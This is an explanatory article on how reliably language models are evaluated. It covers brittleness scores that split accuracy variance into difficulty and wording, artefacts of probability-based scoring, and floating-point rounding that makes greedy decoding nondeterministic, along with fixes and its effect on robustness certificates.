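An average accuracy of 75% can come from a model that always knows the answers to three-quarters of the questions, or from one that gets every question right under three wordings out of four. Romanou and colleagues separate the two cases by splitting the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_q\big(\bar Y_q\big)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_q\big[\operatorname{Var}_w(Y)\big]}_{\text{wording}},$$

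where q runs over the questions, w runs over the wordings, and $\bar Y_q$ is the share of wordings under which the model gets question q right. The brittleness score is the wording part divided by the total.

Take two questions with four wordings each:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
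| Question 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Six of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The two shares, 1 and 0.5, each differ from their average by 0.25, so the difficulty part is 0.25² = 0.0625. The wording part is the average of 0 and 0.25, or 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds.

The score was about one half for most of the open-weight models and above one quarter for the two commercial models. These scores depend on the set of changes used, and harsher changes would raise them for every model.

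### A high score can mean few changed answers

Because the score is a ratio, it can be high for a model that almost never changes its answer. Consider two models tested on 100 questions with four wordings each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under every wording | 99 questions | 40 questions |
| Wrong under every wording | None | 40 questions |
| Changes with the wording | 1 question, right 3 times out of 4 | 20 questions, right 2 times out of 4 |
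| Accuracy | 99.75% | 50% |
| Variance from wording | 0.0019 | 0.05 |
| Brittleness score | 75% | 20% |

Model A is far more dependable, but its score is almost four times as high because difficulty contributes very little to the total. Publishing the variance from wording next to the ratio would keep readers from concluding that Model A is less dependable.

The same problem affects comparisons between tests. On MMLU and GPQA, wording accounted for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models now know enough to do about equally well. Guessing is another possible explanation for questions as hard as GPQA's. If a model guesses anew each time a question is reworded, all the questions are equally difficult for it in the long run, and nearly all the variance comes from wording. The score cannot show whether a typo disrupted a model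 that knew the answer or the model never knew it.

The brittleness score also includes random variation between runs, because language models can answer an identical prompt differently each time and each model answered each wording only once. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, whatever the wording. One run of each of four wordings might give two right and two wrong answers, as in question 2 above, and the calculation would attribute all of that variance to wording. The score is therefore an upper limit on the effect of wording. Repeating each wording several times would separate that effect from random variation.

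Despite these problems, the decomposition detects changes in individual answers that the spread can miss. If a model gets only the first of two questions right with one wording, and only the second right with another, its accuracy is 50% with both. The spread is zero even though both answers changed. This seems to happen often. In tests of four models, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that 54% of the variability for each example came from the interaction between the wording and the example. A single wording was rarely the best or the worst for all examples.

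Difficulty and brittleness are also easy to confuse when the results are grades instead of right or wrong answers. Xie and colleagues had a language model grade the responses to 11 versions of each instruction on a scale of 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average grades had more consistent grades, which they call a scaling law. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because one low grade both lowers the average and increases the spread. If all eleven responses score 95, the standard deviation is 0. If one of them scores 20 instead, the average falls to 88 and the standard deviation rises to 22. Changing the prompts was a better test, and they found that adding specialist terms and explicit directions reduced the standard deviation by 40.7% on coding tasks.

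### Is the model sensitive, or the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. In one common method, researchers ignore the model's written answer and count the option to which the model gives the highest probability, such as A, B, C or D, as its choice. If the prompt asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option", the model is about to write "I" when these probabilities are measured, so they may mean little.

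The study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and compared this kind of scoring with a second language model that judged whether the written answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the first method, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 results with a standard deviation of 0.5 can differ by at most about 2.5 points, so 1.7 was probably meant.) The judge also reduced Llama 2's standard deviation from 14 points to 2, which suggests that older models were steadier than they had seemed.

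This objection applies directly to Sclar and colleagues, whose main results, including the spread of 76 points, come from probability scoring. It applies less directly to Romanou and colleagues, who let the model write its answer and then extract the letter from a marked place in the text. An answer given anywhere else counts as wrong, which may explain why Llama 3.1 8B scored below chance. Having a judge read the full answers could test this explanation.

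Whether an answer that the scoring program can't read is only an artefact of scoring depends on how the model is used. A person reading the reply would still find the answer, but the model has failed if its reply goes to a program that expects the letter in a fixed place.

Some sensitivity remains even with better scoring. Hua and colleagues asked people to mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. On GPQA, only 52% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. Across all six tests the figure was 73%, which they describe as high agreement, but more than a quarter of the questions still changed result with the template. Average accuracy can stay steady despite these changes because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

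Their results can be put on the same scale as the brittleness score. They report agreement across templates as Fleiss' κ, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For k wordings, the two measures are related by

$$\text{brittleness score}=(1-\kappa)\,\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

In the example with two questions, κ is 1/9 and k is 4, so the brittleness score is again two thirds. For GPQA, κ was 0.67 with 12 templates, which gives a score of 30%. The other five tests score between 19% and 25%. These scores are lower than those of most open-weight models in *Brittlebench*, as expected, because the templates left the questions themselves intact. But even when people mark the answers, differences between templates account for at least 19% of the variance on each test.

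The rankings also remained partly unstable. For the four open-weight models, using the judge raised the average rank correlation across templates from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. Adding three commercial models raised the GPQA figure to 0.90, perhaps because some models were so much better than others that no template could reverse their order.

### Does a larger model solve the problem?

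Making models larger has not alone removed prompt sensitivity. Sadrieh cites a comparison by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version, although the larger model performed better on average. In *Brittlebench*, padding reduced Qwen3 8B's performance more than twice as much as that of the smaller Qwen3 4B.

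The claim that the best commercial models are about as sensitive as open-weight ones holds mainly for word-level changes. Averaged over the four kinds of change, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points, less than any open-weight model in the comparison. GPT-5 lost 5.1 points, more than several of the open-weight models.

Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and both Llama 3.1 models did better with them. This is encouraging because people reword questions far more often than they put quotation marks around them. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made awkward questions clearer. *Brittlebench* and *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) both warn that models may handle model-written text more easily, so paraphrases by ordinary users would be a harder test.

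One possible remedy is to train on many wordings of the same task, but Sadrieh found that the wordings often conflict. For 57% of the network's weights, at least two wordings pushed the weight in opposite directions, and these changes partly cancel when training averages them. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variance for each example when training could adjust all the weights, with little loss of accuracy.

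### Newer models and longer reasoning

GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in *Brittlebench*, so its results may not apply when the model reasons more. Romanou and colleagues tested whether it would help Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning before answering. The loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. They also found that these changes lowered the quality of the written reasoning, and that better reasoning was associated with right answers. The evidence for the second finding is weak because the grading model could see the correct answer.

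*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a more favourable result for reasoning models. The study tested them on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test with no extra instruction, with an expert persona and with a fixed answer format. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% in all three conditions, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Because the questions did not change and the models answered nearly all of them correctly, the study does not show how the models would handle damaged wording or questions at the limit of their ability.

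Some newer models still depend heavily on the form of the prompt. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 36% to 67% on five legal classification tasks on which two Claude models scored at least 87%. On one task, it answered "yes" 98.7% of the time when the prompt contained worked examples and 45.5% of the time with a simpler prompt, when the correct answer was "yes" about half the time. Unreadable answers cannot easily explain the difference, since the answers were plainly "yes". However, the prompts differed in more than wording, because the simpler one also left out the examples.

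For tasks without an agreed answer, testers can only check whether the output stays the same. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. The model kept 84% to 89% of its original labels under three rewordings of its instructions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in the choices of four models when it reworded dilemmas about what to protect first. That study discarded any rewording that either of two judging models rejected, and compared 262 of the original 285 prompts. An overall rate can stay steady while individual choices change in opposite directions.

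Results on creative tasks vary more with wording. *AlienBench* (2026) has models invent a creature from another planet and scores how far it departs from familiar forms. Across six wordings, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher under four of the wordings and GPT-6 Astra under the other two. The wordings differed in the verb and in the terms for the creature and the planet, which may legitimately suggest different creatures when the request is open-ended. Because there is no correct answer to hold fixed, nobody can tell how much of this variation is brittleness.

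## Language models run twice on the same prompt: rounding errors that change the answer

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate. At each step the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the program running the model usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text because computers round the numbers they add.

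### A sum that depends on the order

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 rounds to 1,250. Language models commonly use BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 also rounds to 1. FP32, a 32-bit format with gaps 65,536 times smaller, gives the same result in both orders.

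A language model computes sums with thousands of terms, and the order in which it adds the terms can depend on how busy the server is. Servers group requests from different users into a batch and process them together. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

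*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes most of the variation to these changes in batch size. A more common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, but running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit. The server therefore gives the same output for the same batch, but users cannot control which other requests are in it.

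### One token, then a different text

Rounding changes the chosen token only if the top two are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Rounding can erase the first run's lead of almost six percentage points because it corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two tokens' scores, which is a single BF16 step for scores between 16 and 32.

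The program then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model uses it to compute every later token. From that point on, the two runs have different inputs.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so the larger group must have split many more times later.

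Rounding errors are more likely to change a long output than a short one. If they changed one token in 1,000 on average, a 100-token answer would come out the same about 90% of the time, but a 10,000-token chain of reasoning almost never would.

### How far accuracy and length vary

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on two types of GPU, using two or four GPUs and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests, which makes 12 configurations. The table shows standard deviations across the configurations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems. Accuracy is in percentage points and length is in tokens. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with steps eight times finer than those of BF16.

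| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

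The paper's summary gives the largest effects as "up to 9% variation" in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. These figures are standard deviations, so the full ranges are wider. For 12 results to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must differ by at least 17.5 points, which means the best has at least six more of the 30 problems correct. If two models differed by that much, one would normally look clearly better.

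The effect on accuracy is much smaller in a larger test. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16, although the text diverged on over 90% of the problems. Either most of the altered texts reached the same answer or gains and losses must have cancelled out. In FP32, only 2.2% of the texts diverged.

FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the texts diverged.

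### Identical results at any batch size

Another solution is to keep the low precision but fix the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that contain long sums so that batch size no longer affects the order. For instance, a standard program might divide a sum over 1,000 elements into as many equal parts as it needs to keep the cores busy. The new version always uses blocks of 256, with the remaining 232 elements in the last block. With these changes, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

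The fixed order makes the model slower. Generating 1,000 short texts with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with the standard program, 55 seconds with the first fixed-order version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The matrix multiplications alone lost about 20% of their speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving language models, adopted the same approach. The results can still differ between types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a system that also removes this difference by using only operations that the floating-point standard defines exactly.

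Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that identical output shouldn't be the goal, because a single fixed answer hides a model's uncertainty and its rare harmful outputs. They would rather keep the distribution of answers and their meaning stable. This is a good reason not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but a weaker argument against fixing the arithmetic, because a server with fixed arithmetic can still draw tokens at random. The variation then comes only from the model's probabilities. Fixed arithmetic also doesn't make an answer more reliable. If two tokens are almost tied, it repeats whichever one the rounding favoured.

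### A huge ratio from a tiny change

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured how rounding errors grow inside a model. They changed the embeddings of a prompt by a small amount ε in a direction v of length 1 and computed

$$D(\varepsilon,v)=\frac{\|f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\|_2}{\varepsilon},$$

where f(x) is the list of numbers from which the model calculates its token scores. In exact arithmetic, this ratio approaches the directional condition number as ε shrinks. The standard condition number is the factor by which a computation magnifies a small input change in the worst direction, while the directional version gives the factor for one chosen direction. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the directional condition number of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from almost 0 to 615.

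On a real computer, the measured ratio also depends on the size of the change. Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes, here with approximate sizes for FP32:

| Regime | Size of the change | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Below about 10⁻¹⁰ | None, because rounding removes the change |
| Chaotic | Around 10⁻¹⁰ and somewhat above | Rounding errors dominate, and the ratio is large in every direction |
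| Signal-dominated | For example, 0.1 | The output changes most in the directions with the largest condition numbers |

With BF16 the same pattern appears at larger changes, and with 64-bit numbers at smaller ones.

The researchers then moved the input along a sensitive direction in tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the step size. They used general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA and harmful requests from AdvBench, with 100 prompts from each for Llama and 10 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The last column gives the average gap between the scores of the top two tokens.

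| Model and prompts | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Largest change in the output | Lead of the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 3,780,000 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 8,840,000 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | 676,000 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TruthfulQA | 263,000 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.98 |

The median is zero because most steps are too small to change any stored number. The mean is very large because an occasional step makes the output jump, and the calculation divides that jump by the tiny step size. Suppose there are 1,000 steps of 10⁻¹³ each, and the output stays the same in 990 of them and jumps by 0.00001 in the other ten. The ratio of output change to input change is 100 million for each jump, so the mean is one million and the median is zero. But even if all ten jumps go in the same direction, the output moves by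 only 0.0001 in total.

Changes this small hardly affect the choice of the next token. In three of the four tests, the top token's lead stayed the same to four decimal places. In the fourth, Llama on TruthfulQA, the lead averaged 0.54 and fell as low as 0.50.

To see the top token change, Islam and colleagues had to construct a near tie. They adjusted the input until the top two tokens had almost equal scores, then changed it by up to 10⁻⁸ in two directions and recorded which token scored highest at each point of a grid. About 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens, and the grid split into roughly 800 separate regions. The experiment shows what happens near a tie but not how often near ties occur. Yuan and colleagues found that small gaps between the top two tokens' scores are common in reasoning models, which is better evidence that the problem matters in practice. Islam and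 colleagues also suggest that rounding explains many failures in systems of several cooperating models, but they did not test any such system.

Averaging can separate the model's own sensitivity from rounding noise. In one direction, the true condition number was 615. A single measurement gave more than 900, while averaging the outputs over 100 slightly different inputs gave about 600.

### Differences that keep growing

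For a process that repeats, chaos has a stricter meaning. Start the process from two states a tiny distance δ₀ apart, and let δₙ be the distance after n steps. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which the states separate:

$$\lambda=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\ln\frac{|\delta_n|}{|\delta_0|},$$

where δ₀ is so small that the distance never stops being tiny. In the model of the robot arm, a share a of the old error remains after each step, so the exponent is ln a. It is negative if the policy corrects its errors and positive if it makes them worse. With an exponent of 0.3, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 0.01 in about 107 steps. With an exponent of −0.3, it dies out.

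Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, measured this exponent in a loop that feeds a model's output back as its input. The model takes a fixed prompt followed by one embedding and computes a probability for each possible next token. The loop then replaces that embedding with the average of all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities.

In ordinary text generation, the program picks one token at each step and adds it to the text. This usually discards small differences in probability, since the token is the same whether its probability was 60% or 61%. The weighted average carries those differences into the next step, so they can build up.

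The loop either settled into a repeating text or kept changing without a detectable period, depending on the temperature and on a vector Jones added inside the network. Jones took 192 settings for each outcome in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, and ran each setting twice in 64-bit arithmetic. The two runs differed only in how the program grouped the settings into batches.

| Result after up to 1,500 steps | Chaotic settings | Periodic settings |
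|---|---|---|
| The two runs differed by more than 1% | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| The most probable tokens came to differ | 173 of 192 | 7 of 192 |

When the matrices kept the same shape in both runs, the results were identical to the last bit in every setting, which confirms that the batching caused the differences. In BF16, however, the precision that language models commonly use, almost all the periodic loops also separated within one or two steps, so a stable loop gave little protection.

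Batch size affected ordinary greedy decoding much less than reasoning in which the model fed back weighted averages instead of chosen tokens. On 256 school mathematics problems, switching between batches of 8 and 16 changed 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with greedy decoding and 21% with weighted averages. In three reasoning models that fed back ordinary sampled tokens, all 132 changed answers were to problems on which the model had reached a length limit in at least one run. Rounding seems to have changed mainly whether the model finished within the limit.

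A positive exponent doesn't indicate wrong answers either. Qwen2.5-7B's multiplication accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower with prompts that made its loop chaotic, but the gap disappeared once Jones controlled for problem difficulty.

### Repeating the unchanged run first

Before testers attribute a changed answer to a perturbation, they need to know how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers change when a tester rewords the prompts, but 80 change when the tester reruns the original prompts. The rewording then explains only about 20 of the changes.

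The repeat run has to include the variation that occurs in normal use. On an idle server, the same prompt may always run in a batch of one and give the same text every time. The tester would measure a baseline of zero, which would be too low for a busy server. Varying the batch size and the type of GPU gives a more realistic baseline.

Testers should also report the absolute change in output beside any ratio, and compare it with the top score's lead over the runner-up. If an input change of 10⁻¹⁰ moves the gap between the two scores by 0.0001, the ratio is one million, but the change is too small to reverse a lead of 0.5. An input change of 0.2 that moves the gap by 0.6 can reverse that lead, even though the ratio is only 3.

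### Proofs that rounding can break

Rounding also affects formal verification, because most proofs describe a network that computes with exact numbers, while the deployed network rounds. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that two verifiers can give false guarantees. Making the verifier exact does not solve the problem, because the deployed network still rounds.

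In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified verifier that uses exact arithmetic. It certifies an image if the margin is greater than Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin and ε is the L2 budget. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found pairs of inputs that contradicted the certificates, but only at distances between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. These failures have no practical importance because the distances are far smaller than one brightness step in a single colour value. At the usual budgets, Murray found no false certificates for test images.

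Murray then altered the weights of the MNIST classifier so that the network added one million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracted it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But in FP32, neighbouring numbers near one million are about 0.06 apart, so the network loses much of the detail in those values. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a similar change, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

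A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray instead requires the margin to exceed Lε plus an upper bound on the total rounding error for any input within the budget. The new check rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false, and it took milliseconds per image. It certified almost as many correctly classified images as the old check, except on CIFAR-10.

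The order of additions can also invalidate a proof of robustness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier's guarantee can hold for the network in exact arithmetic but fail for the deployed network if the verifier does not account for the order in which the deployed program adds. They built networks whose behaviour depended on the precision or on that order, and every verifier they tested gave a false guarantee for at least one of them. If the program always adds in the same known order, a verifier can calculate its bounds in that order, with the same precision and rounding, and its guarantee then holds for the deployed network.
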